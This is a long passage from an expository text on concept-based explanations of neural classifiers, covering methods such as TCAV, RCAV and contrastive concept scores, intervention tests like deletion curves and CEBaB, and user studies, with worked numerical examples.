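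*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) describes a class by prototypes of its relevance patterns, and an analyst can compare a single prediction with these prototypes. Suppose stripes contribute 3 and the mane 0 in half of the zebra photographs, and the reverse in the other half. The class average is 1.5 for each concept, which matches none of the photographs, but each photograph matches one of two prototypes, (3, 0) or (0, 3). If a new photograph had a high zebra logit but contributions of 0 from both concepts, it would match neither prototype, and the analyst would know to look for another reason for the prediction.

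### Explaining the choice between two classes

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) turns the margin calculation from the zebra example into a general method. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation to extract ten concepts from images of a target class, then applies integrated gradients to the target logit minus the logit of a rival class, called the foil. A positive score means the concept favours the target, and a negative score means it favours the foil. Such scores could help explain why the retinopathy model confuses grade 1 with grade 2.

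Each score is the sum of two parts, the effect on the target logit and the effect on the foil logit with its sign reversed. In the zebra example, horse shape has parts of 3.2 and −3.2, and stripes have parts of 2.0 and 1.0. A shared concept such as horse shape has a total near zero, and so does an irrelevant concept, but only the irrelevant concept's parts are both small.

Visser and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Their main example compares the beagle with the English foxhound, two breeds the network often confuses. One of the ten beagle concepts had a strongly negative score, so it favoured the foxhound even though it came from pictures of beagles. Another was among the most important concepts for the beagle logit but mattered much less for the choice between the breeds. Several concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the choice partly cancelled out. When the beagle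 was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts moved the margin in the predicted direction more than removing random ones did. The ranking outperformed an ordinary ranking for the target class most clearly on concepts that favour the foil. Part of that advantage is expected, because an ordinary ranking is designed to find concepts that matter to the target, not evidence for the foil.

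Another experiment tested whether the selected concepts affect only the choice between the two classes or also the evidence for broader categories. If removing the concepts changes the margin of beagle over foxhound by 1 and the margin of dogs over everything else by 3, their specificity to that choice is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Across twelve target classes, specificity tended to rise as the foil became less similar to the target. For beagle and foxhound, it was low when measured against the broader category of dogs, so the concepts that matter most for this choice also provide much of the general evidence for "dog".

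Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores because the ten concepts reproduce the activations only approximately. They also state that class-specific dictionaries do not provide one set of concepts for comparing all classes. A zebra dictionary, for instance, would probably lack the plain brown coat mentioned in the previous section. Visser and colleagues suggest testing shared dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders. An analyst who has to use class-specific dictionaries can repeat the analysis with the foil's dictionary and look for concepts that appear in only one of the two.

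### What an average over the class hides

Most of these methods score one image at a time and then average the scores over the class examples. The table shows how much three invented concepts contribute to the zebra logit in 100 photographs. The five photographs in which C contributes a large amount are among those in which B contributes −3.

| Concept | Contributions | Mean | Mean size without sign | Photographs in which it ranks first |
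|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in all 100 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| B | 3 in 50, −3 in 50 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| C | 20 in 5, 0 in 95 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The mean effect on the logit ranks concept B last because B's positive and negative effects cancel, even though B changes the logit more than A does in every photograph. Averaging the absolute values ranks B first but hides that B lowers the logit in half of the photographs. Neither average distinguishes A, which has a small effect in every photograph, from C, which has a large effect in a few and is absent from the rest. Visser and colleagues define both averages. An analyst can distinguish all three concepts by reporting both averages with a histogram of each concept's effects.

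Contributions also change with the class examples, as in the two-input model of the first section, so the ranking can change too. In close-ups of zebras, the average amounts might be 1 for grass, 2 for horse shape and 4 for stripes. The contributions to the zebra logit are then 0.1, 1.6 and 4.0, and stripes replace horse shape as the top-ranked concept.

Analysts must also decide whether to average over all images of zebras, all images that the network labels "zebra", or only its mistakes. The images labelled "zebra" leave out zebras that the network failed to recognise and include other animals that it mistook for zebras. If the network misses zebras with faint stripes, averaging over the images it labels "zebra" would overstate how much stripes usually contribute, and comparing this average with the average for the missed zebras would point to the cause of the errors.

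## Checking relevance by intervention

If a ranking of concepts is right, removing the top concept should change the class's logit more than removing one ranked near the bottom. An analyst can check this by removing concepts from the activations or the input and rerunning the model. The analyst can also test the ranking method on a network trained on data with a planted feature, which provides some independent evidence of what the network relies on.

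### Removing concepts from the activations

A deletion test removes the concepts one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the logit after each step. An insertion test starts without any of the concepts and adds them in the same order. With a good ranking, the logit falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion.

In the zebra example of the previous section, horse shape contributes 3.2 to the zebra logit, stripes 2.0 and grass 0.5. The table compares this order, largest contribution first, with its reverse. Each average is the mean height of the line through the listed points.

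| Order | Logit during deletion | Average | Logit during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, stripes, grass | 5.7, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.95 | 0, 3.2, 5.2, 5.7 | 3.75 |
| Grass, stripes, shape | 5.7, 5.2, 3.2, 0 | 3.75 | 0, 0.5, 2.5, 5.7 | 1.95 |

A ranking by contribution can't fail this test, because the model is linear. The test is more informative when the layers after the concepts are nonlinear or the ranking comes from a different rule.

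Removing a concept means replacing its amount with a baseline value, which was zero in the table. If the analyst instead uses the amounts from the previous section's average horse photograph, stripes are the only concept whose removal lowers the zebra logit, from 5.7 to 3.7. The ranking that did best with zeros now does worse than one that starts with stripes. A deletion test favours rankings that use the same baseline as the test, so a good result is more convincing if it also holds for a second baseline.

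Removal can also create activations that no real input produces. Suppose that in every animal photograph the amounts of striped coat and plain coat add up to 2. One network computes the zebra logit as the amount of stripes, and another computes it as 2 minus the amount of plain coat, so they give the same logit for every photograph. But if an analyst takes a zebra photograph with 2 of stripes and 0 of plain coat and sets the stripes to 0, the first network's logit falls from 2 to 0 and the second's stays at 2. The test detects a real difference between the two computations, but that difference doesn't affect the logit for any actual photograph.

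In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) translate a classifier's activations into CLIP's vector space, where the text encoder supplies a direction for any word. They erase concepts there and translate the result back. One of their three erasure methods first rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concept directions. With the network VGG19, this rewriting often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, so they did not use the method for that network. Every deletion test needs the same control, rebuilding the activations without removing a concept to see whether the logit changes.

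Erasing a concept can also fail to remove it. For a set of photographs with wheels, a separately trained wheel detector gave a reading of 0.92 on the original activations. The reading fell to 0.79 after Canizales and colleagues erased "wheels" and to 0.84 after they erased "ears", though translating the activations back and forth may account for part of both drops. With another method of translating the activations back, which they rejected, erasing "wheels" raised the reading to 10.6.

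Removing one concept also disturbs related concepts, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a photograph gives them the values (2, 1). The direction for "striped" is (1, 0) and the direction for "black and white" is (0.6, 0.8), so the photograph has a reading of 2 on both. Subtracting the stripes leaves (0, 1), which lowers the reading for "black and white" to 0.8. To keep that reading at 2, the activations must become (0, 2.5), and the second activation may then be higher than in any real photograph. The erasure method that Canizales and colleagues propose keeps all other readings unchanged in this way. It sets the reading of the erased concept to zero and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible.

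### A finite step in place of the gradient

Instead of removing a concept, an analyst can add more of it. Pfau and colleagues do this in Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), the variant of TCAV whose permutation test an earlier section described. The sensitivity of an input x is

s(x) = p(f(x) + αv) − p(f(x))

where f(x) is the layer's activations, v is the CAV with length 1, α is the size of the step, and p is the class's probability computed from the activations. TCAV uses the slope of the logit at f(x) and never moves away from that point.

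A finite step can detect effects that the slope misses. Suppose the zebra logit stays at 0 until the amount of stripes reaches 3, then rises by 1 per unit. For a photograph with a stripe amount of 2, the slope is zero, but a step of 2 raises the logit to 1. A forward step doesn't help if the logit has already levelled off. RCAV's class score, unlike TCAV's, counts a change of exactly zero as positive, so if the logit has levelled off on every photograph, the concept could get the highest possible score from RCAV and the lowest from TCAV. Taking a step in each direction avoids this ambiguity.

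### Networks trained on planted features

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They trained four networks on versions of the data with more or less reliable captions. In the cleanest version, every caption named the right class. In the others, they replaced some captions with random words, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both.

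To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on images without captions. High accuracy indicated reliance on the picture, and low accuracy indicated reliance on the caption. They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class. The examples for the picture concept were images of the class, and those for the caption concept were captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

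The concept scores were consistent with the networks' accuracy without captions. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the picture concept scored high in each. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth. A network that follows the caption when there is one and uses the picture otherwise would also do well on images without captions. Testing it on pictures of cabs captioned "cucumber" would reveal its reliance on captions. The picture concept is also an easy case for TCAV, because images of cabs define both the concept and the class.

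Pfau and colleagues measured the effect of a planted feature on each image separately. They took microscope images of lymph nodes and raised the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that a network could learn contrast as a sign of cancer. After training the network, they changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction changed. A good sensitivity score should be higher for images whose predictions changed more.

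At the earliest of four layers, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive of two images 92% of the time and TCAV 45% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the other three layers, RCAV was right 83% to 91% of the time and TCAV 68% to 70%. Pfau and colleagues conclude that TCAV's explanations of single images are no better than random, but these figures support that conclusion only at the earliest layer.

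RCAV's advantage may come more from measuring changes in probability, as the test does, than from using a finite step. When a network already gives a class a probability of 99.9%, even a large rise in the logit hardly changes that probability. The size of the step seems to matter less, since RCAV still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly with a step a hundred times smaller than usual, at the layer where TCAV ordered 45% correctly. The average change in probability also grew in proportion to the step, up to the usual step size, so the network's response was close to linear.

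RCAV did worse on a second dataset, pictures of clothing in which the T-shirts had a spiral texture and other shirts had zigzags. It ordered 64% of the pairs correctly, compared with 53% for TCAV. To find out why, Pfau and colleagues compared each picture's activations before and after changing its texture. A single vector could reproduce all the shifts if they pointed in the same direction. The best one reproduced only 24% to 44% of their size, depending on the layer, compared with 37% to 84% for the contrast changes. No CAV could therefore have represented these textures well, however many examples it was trained on.

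### Changing the concept and holding the rest fixed

A planted feature shows whether a method works on that feature. To learn what a feature does in an ordinary model, an analyst has to change the feature in real inputs. Goyal and colleagues gave this effect a formal definition in 2019, the causal concept effect:

E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

Here f is the model's output, and do(C = 1) means putting the concept into the input, whatever else the input contains. Without the "do", the formula compares inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that don't.

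The two comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose half of all photographs show stripes, and grass appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. Then 80% of the photographs with grass show stripes, and 20% of those without grass do. The table gives the results for two networks, where "stripes" and "grass" are 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Zebra logit | Average with grass | Average without grass | Difference | Causal effect of grass |
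|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| stripes − 0.6 × grass | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

Grass has no effect on the first network's zebra logit, but the logit is much higher on photographs with grass because those photographs tend to show stripes. In the second network, grass lowers the zebra logit, but the correlation between grass and stripes hides this effect completely.

Measuring the causal effect requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, and such pairs rarely occur naturally. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) created them by asking online workers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what a review implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving everything else alone. For example, a worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint but keep the remark about the rude waiter. Five other workers labelled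 each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole review from one to five stars. The final dataset has 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change.

The pairs show how an aspect affects both people's ratings and a model's. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict star ratings and measured the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

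| Aspect | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people but reacts about 45% more strongly than they do to service. A faithful explanation of BERT should reproduce the right-hand column, including this exaggeration.

The effect of removing an aspect depends on what the review said about it. Deleting praise for the food lowered BERT's rating by 0.82 stars on average, while deleting criticism raised it by 1.00. In a sample with equal numbers of both, these effects would nearly cancel, averaging 0.09 stars, even though food matters more to the rating than any other aspect.

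Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test explanation methods. Each method estimated how BERT's output would change for a particular review and edit, and the researchers measured the distance between this estimate and the actual change. One measure compared only the direction of the change, another only its size, and a third both.

The simplest baseline did best overall. To estimate how BERT's output would change if a review praised the food instead of criticising it, the baseline finds a different review that praises the food and has the same labels for service, ambiance and noise. It then subtracts BERT's output for the first review from its output for the second. Only two other methods matched the baseline on any of the measures, a linear model that predicts BERT's output from the aspect labels and a method that removes a concept from the activations by repeatedly finding and deleting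 directions that reveal it. TCAV did worse than both the baseline and the linear model.

TCAV was at a disadvantage, however, because the adapted version multiplies the gradient for each star rating by the CAV of the aspect. Its estimate for a review is therefore the same whether the edit turns criticism of the food into praise or just deletes it. Those edits actually change BERT's output by an average of 1.90 and 1.00 stars. The baseline and the linear model took into account which edit was made. The test also did not check how well TCAV compares concepts across a whole class, which is what it was designed for. It does show that a TCAV sensitivity is a poor estimate of how much a real change in the input would change the output.

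The baseline succeeds because it holds the other labelled aspects fixed, which is feasible with four aspects and thousands of reviews. With photographs, an analyst would need images that match in every other feature that matters to the network. Human edits are also limited because many workers had to rewrite much of a review to reach their goal, so some of the measured effects may include changes in length or tone.

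### Sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary

These tests change one concept at a time, except for the deletion and insertion curves, which change several in a fixed order. Testing single concepts can mislead when a prediction depends on a combination. For example, given a photograph that shows stripes and a mane, one network might predict "zebra" from either feature alone, while another might need both.

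| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove stripes only | still zebra | no longer zebra |
| Remove mane only | still zebra | no longer zebra |
| Remove both | no longer zebra | no longer zebra |
| Smallest sets that preserve the prediction | {stripes}, {mane} | {stripes, mane} |
| Smallest sets whose removal changes it | {stripes, mane} | {stripes}, {mane} |

The first network's features are redundant. Removing either one changes nothing, so a test of single concepts would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

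Canizales and colleagues search for both kinds of set. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction while the others remain. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that a set would no longer qualify if any concept were left out. Canizales and colleagues describe the contrastive sets as necessary, but an individual concept in such a set may not be, as in the first network.

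Every abductive set shares at least one concept with every contrastive set. If they shared none, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, so the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. One search method uses this fact to propose new candidates from the sets it has already found.

Strictly speaking, an abductive set must preserve the prediction whichever of the other concepts are present. With 300 concepts, verifying a set of one would require 2²⁹⁹ checks. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so a single check with all other concepts erased is enough. They tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the network and the kind of image. So for some classes,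 a set judged sufficient with all other concepts erased often fails to preserve the prediction when a few of them are restored.

The results for photographs of deer, with CLIP as the classifier, seem to show that the concepts are redundant. With the paper's own erasure method, keeping only "hunting" preserved the prediction in 74% of the images. Keeping only "wildlife" did so in 64%, and keeping "rack" (a word for antlers) and "forest" did so in 62%. The most common contrastive set contained all four concepts and applied to only 24% of the images.

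Erasing "hunting" alone with another method, LEACE, changed the prediction in 58% of the images. LEACE removes all information that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, which probably includes part of what the network encodes about wildlife and forests. The paper's own method deliberately keeps the readings of the other concepts unchanged. Whether "hunting" looks redundant therefore depends on how much information about related concepts the erasure also removes.

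The results also depend on the choice of images and words. The most frequent sets were mostly the same in two random halves of the images, but both halves came from the same dataset. Canizales and colleagues included only images whose prediction changed when they erased the entire vocabulary of 150 to 300 words, so the results leave out images that the network recognises by something the vocabulary doesn't cover.

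To assess how plausible the sets are, Canizales and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, which words in the vocabulary are relevant to each class. The search doesn't use these ratings, so they can't affect which sets pass the erasure tests. They measure whether a word and a class are associated in meaning, and a classifier may use a feature without that association. For one VGG19 network, keeping only "modest" preserved the prediction "annual crop" in 96% of the satellite images. The network may rely on something irrelevant, or the direction for "modest" may happen to match the texture of a field. Canizales and colleagues suspect that an inaccurate translation into CLIP's space, rather than the network's reasoning, may explain why VGG19 had the fewest plausible sets.

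### When a ranking and an intervention disagree

Two interventions on the same concept can give conflicting results. Canizales and colleagues found that erasing certain concepts from the activations changed the prediction. They then used an image generator to remove those concepts from photographs, for example by replacing the sea around ships with white, dirt or grass, and by removing the freight on deck. The classifiers still recognised 96% of the edited images across all the classes tested.

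The activations of the edited images still had positive readings for the missing concepts. Canizales and colleagues conclude that the networks may infer the sea from the rest of the picture. Alternatively, the direction for "sea" may partly represent ships, because the two often appear together, in which case erasing "sea" also erased part of the network's representation of the ship. Either way, it would be wrong to tell a user that the classifier needs to see water to recognise a ship. Claims about a visible feature need to be tested by changing the image, because a result from the activations only supports a claim about a direction inside the network.

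A concept may also rank high even though removing it has no effect. If the ranking uses gradients, the concept may be absent from the class examples, which the analyst can check by measuring how much of it they contain. If the concept is present, redundancy is a likely cause, and the analyst can look for it by removing concepts in pairs. Ten concepts make 45 pairs, but 300 make 44,850, so with a long list the analyst has to guess which concepts could replace each other.

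Removing a low-ranked concept can also change the logit a lot. A ranking by gradients may place the concept too low because the logit has levelled off, and a ranking by association may do so because the concept is a suppressor, like the light reading in the first section. If neither explanation fits, the removal may have produced activations unlike those from any real input. The analyst can check this by repeating the test with a value taken from a real photograph of another class.

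Whether a feature is redundant also depends on the class examples. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs show both stripes and a mane and 10 show only the stripes, then removing the stripes changes the prediction in 10% of the photographs for the network that needs only one of the two features. In a collection of close-ups that never show the mane, it changes the prediction in all of them. An analyst who suspects that two features are redundant should therefore look for photographs that show only one of them, and separately report the effect of removing it from those photographs.

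## What people learn from a list of relevant features

An explanation can match what a model computes and still be of little use to its reader. People want lists of relevant features to compare a model's reasons with what they know, notice when it relies on something it should not, and get ideas about the subject itself. Researchers have tried these uses with a medical specialist, chess grandmasters and online workers, and the results were mixed.

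### The argument for insight

Concept-based explanations describe a model in words that someone who knows the subject can check. A doctor can say whether a certain kind of aneurysm should count towards a mild diagnosis, but not whether a weight of 0.3 on one pixel is reasonable.

A list of relevant features can reveal a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in the training data but has no real connection with it. Kim and colleagues used an image search engine to collect 30 pictures per concept and found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Presumably many training photographs show someone holding the dumbbell. If so, the network should do worse on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

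Kim and colleagues also argue that saliency maps, the older alternative, fail to convey this kind of information. They showed 50 online workers saliency maps for the networks trained on captioned photographs, described in the previous section, and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The workers did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have understood those better.

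### A doctor's view of the retinopathy model

Kim and colleagues used the diabetic retinopathy model to compare TCAV scores with medical knowledge. They tested features that doctors look for, such as microaneurysms and laser treatment scars, and discussed the results with a specialist.

At grade 4, the most advanced stage, scores were high for the features doctors associate with that grade and low for one they do not. At grade 1, as described in an earlier section, aneurysms scored relatively high even though they are typical of grade 2. The specialist said she would like to tell the model to give them less importance for grade 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV may help experts interpret and correct a model's errors when they disagree with it.

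The agreement at grade 4 is weak evidence that the explanation is right, because the melanoma study described earlier also produced medically plausible scores from CAVs that its researchers considered meaningless. The disagreement at grade 1 is more useful because it gives the specialist something specific to investigate. But she can't tell from the TCAV score alone what to change. Suppose a grade 1 image has logits of 3.0 for grade 1 and 3.2 for grade 2, and the aneurysms contribute 0.5 to the first and 1.0 to the second. Removing only their contribution to the grade 1 logit lowers it to 2.5 and makes the error worse. Removing both contributions gives 2.5 and 2.2, so the model correctly predicts grade 1.

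The study involved one specialist and one model, and Kim and colleagues do not report changing the model on her advice. It shows that a concept score can start a useful conversation with an expert, but not that the conversation leads to a better model.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

A more ambitious hope is that people can learn something new from a model that outperforms them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human knowledge and plays better than any person. AlphaZero chooses moves instead of classifying images, but its network also has layers where researchers can look for concept directions.

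Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and others it judged to be worse. They then looked for a direction v in a layer's activations such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse continuation. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose one with few nonzero entries. They kept a concept only if it passed two further tests. Examples of it had to help another AI agent play similar positions better, and it had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.

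Four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, then took part in a three-phase experiment. They first solved chess positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts, and finally solved a new set. Each phase had 12 to 16 positions. In one example, most players would keep attacking the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board.

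After the teaching phase, the grandmasters made the same choices as AlphaZero more often. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says only that the results "suggest an improvement". The grandmasters' comments also indicated that they understood AlphaZero's plans, although there was no sign that they had learned one of the concepts.

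The samples are too small to support a stronger claim. If a player finds AlphaZero's move half the time, chance alone gives their score on 12 positions a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 20 points. Schut and colleagues don't describe a control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have improved through practice, or by realising that the experiment favoured surprising moves.

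Schut and colleagues taught the grandmasters through examples rather than a list of names, because they found the concepts difficult to label without oversimplifying them. Their result therefore supports showing experts well-chosen examples of a direction more than summarising it in a word.

### Predicting what the model will do

People who understand why a classifier makes its decisions should be able to predict some of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each worker saw ten images. For each image, workers in three groups ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and an interface used their ticks to calculate scores for four scene classes. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

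| Explanation | Concepts in the image that workers recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the three concept lists, the last column shows how often the workers' ticks gave the highest score to the class the model predicted. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which correct ticks would give that result, so a worker who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. Any shortfall therefore comes from mistakes in recognising concepts. In ordinary use, the list would sometimes give the highest score to a different class even if every tick were correct.

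Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example images. If the four groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference between 64.8% and 60.0% is about 7 percentage points. The data are then compatible with no advantage or with one of up to 18 points. The study does clearly show that longer lists took more time and did not improve the predictions.

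The workers could see the explanation while making each prediction, so the study measured whether they could apply it, not what they had learned about the model. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. In its experiments on text classifiers, participants first see a description of the task and sometimes the important concepts for each class. They then study examples with the model's predictions, and finally predict the model's output for new texts without any explanation.

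One study compared thousands of combinations of datasets, models and methods, using language models as participants because testing that many with people would be very expensive. Non-negative matrix factorisation gave the best results overall. Singular value decomposition, which allows negative amounts of a concept, did better on several technical measures, but its concepts were less useful for predicting what the model would do. A method can therefore preserve the activations well without helping anyone understand them.

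This kind of test needs a comparison with participants who receive no explanation, and Poché and colleagues included one. If a classifier is right on 90% of texts, a participant who gives the correct label for each text predicts the classifier 90% of the time without learning anything about it. The classifier's mistakes are a better test, because predicting them requires knowing how the classifier departs from the correct answer. Poché and colleagues say that language models do not replace studies with people, but can help decide which methods are worth studying that way.

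### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied whether explanations reveal faults that users don't know about. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had carried the signal in training, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of signal and class.

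When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. They also compared the scores of the ordinary medical concepts in a faulty and a normal network, as an analyst who had never thought of hospital tags would have to do. A statistical test found no significant difference, though such a test can easily miss a real one when the list of concepts is short. More fundamentally, TCAV gives no score to a concept that nobody has tested, so the tag can't appear in that analyst's list.

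In one study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | No warning: normal model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: normal model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
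| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Their table is slightly more favourable to explanations, because even without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was one point lower with TCAV or saliency maps than with predictions alone. But that lower rating, 3, is the middle of the scale, so these participants had doubts but weren't ready to reject the model. One-point differences between medians are also unreliable, since people who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the normal one.

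*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a response to this work, argues more optimistically that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts. Researchers who plant a shortcut can compare the explanations of a faulty model with those of a normal one. An engineer who receives a single trained model usually has no normal version to compare it with, and so has to recognise the problem from one explanation.

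Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV but not extraction, so their result does not settle how well extraction would do. Extraction has already revealed unexpected features, such as the hands in photographs of frogs. But an extraction method can't find a hospital tag if none of its images has one, so an analyst looking for unknown shortcuts should include images from the training data and also look at images the model gets wrong.

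### Recent studies of extracted concepts

User studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested whether people can recognise extracted concepts. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants judged which concepts were recognisable and described each of them in one or two words. The study counts concepts as understandable if people describe the same concept similarly and different concepts of a class differently. *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses on how interpretable a concept looks from the ten images that activate it most. Some participants saw these images with a heatmap of the concept and others saw them without one, to test whether heatmaps help.

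Other studies measured preferences. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), 23 people chose which of two five-concept lists they preferred for an image, and 22 people selected the concepts they considered relevant to an image. Lists that describe the picture well do well on these tasks. If a network recognises zebras by the grass around them, people may prefer the list "stripes, mane, hooves" to the accurate list "grass, dry soil", even though the first list would mislead them about the network. *ConceptViz* (2025) evaluated the usefulness and usability of an interactive tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features by studying how 12 students used it.

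In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) evaluate features without user studies. They match features to labels that people have already given to images, allowing several features per label. They then change the labelled attribute in an image and check whether the matched features respond in the expected direction. This is a stricter test of whether a name fits a feature than asking people for their impressions, but it does not test what a reader can do with the name.

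Recognising a concept is necessary for most uses of a list, so these studies measure something worthwhile. However, none of the tasks described here requires participants to predict a classifier's output or find a fault in it, so a method that does well on them has only been shown to produce concepts people can recognise.

### How long the list can be

When Ramaswamy and colleagues let workers trade the length of an explanation against its accuracy, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The researchers acknowledge that developers debugging a model might accept longer lists. Explaining a large model may require far more concepts than either group would want to read.

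Steerling-8B is a language model with about 33,000 human-labelled concepts and about 101,000 unlabelled ones built into its computation. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the labelled concepts the model's next-token prediction depends on. They calculated how the internal state just before the prediction responds to small changes in the input, and how much of this response the K most active concepts could account for. The score is 0 if the concepts account for all of the response and 1 if they account for none. It fell below 0.1 when K reached about 500.

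Five hundred concepts are only 1.5% of the labelled concepts, but more than fifteen times the maximum of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. Barbiero and colleagues themselves consider 500 difficult for a person to inspect. Participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) needed an average of 25 minutes to work through two features of a vision model. At that pace, 500 would take more than 100 hours. A list for a whole class could be even longer, because different inputs may depend on different concepts.

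Barbiero and colleagues also forced the model to use only its 16 most active concepts. Its predictions then depended on exactly those 16, but they were worse. An analyst who wants to keep the original model can instead shorten the list by combining concepts that belong together, or by explaining only the choice between two classes.

### Conclusions about the model, the data and the world

Readers can take "aneurysms are relevant to grade 1" as a claim about the model, the probe data or the disease, and each claim needs different evidence.

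| Subject | What the reader concludes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Aneurysms raise the grade 1 logit | Interventions on the activations, and on the images if the claim is about visible aneurysms |
| The probe data | In these images, aneurysms often occur together with a prediction of grade 1 | Labels and predictions for the images, with the sampling error |
| The world | Aneurysms are a sign of mild retinopathy | Examinations of patients that do not rely on the model, preferably at several hospitals |

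The statement about the probe data is the easiest to support, but it may not apply to other images. In the earlier example, dogs appeared in the explanation of "corn field" with one probe dataset but not the other. A statement about the model needs causal tests and applies only to the kinds of input tested.

A feature's strong effect on a model or large weight is not enough to support a conclusion about the world. A hospital tag can strongly affect a model's diagnosis without having anything to do with the disease, and a suppressor variable can have a large weight without being a sign of the class. Laser scars may be an excellent clue to grade 4, but they come from treatment, so people can learn little from them about what the advanced disease looks like in an untreated eye.

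The retinopathy and chess studies also differ in what people can learn when a model disagrees with experts. Doctors define the retinopathy grades, so a model that departs from their criteria is probably wrong about the grade. The result of a chess game does not depend on what grandmasters believe, so an unusual plan can prove better than theirs. Doctors could likewise learn from a medical model that predicted an outcome such as later loss of sight, though researchers would still have to confirm the finding in patients.

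### What to disclose with the list

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that developers of concept-based methods publish a fact sheet with them. An analyst who explains a particular class can do the same for the explanation, and should state:

1. The sense of relevance. Do the scores measure association, encoding, sensitivity, contribution or causal effect, and do they concern one logit or the difference between two?
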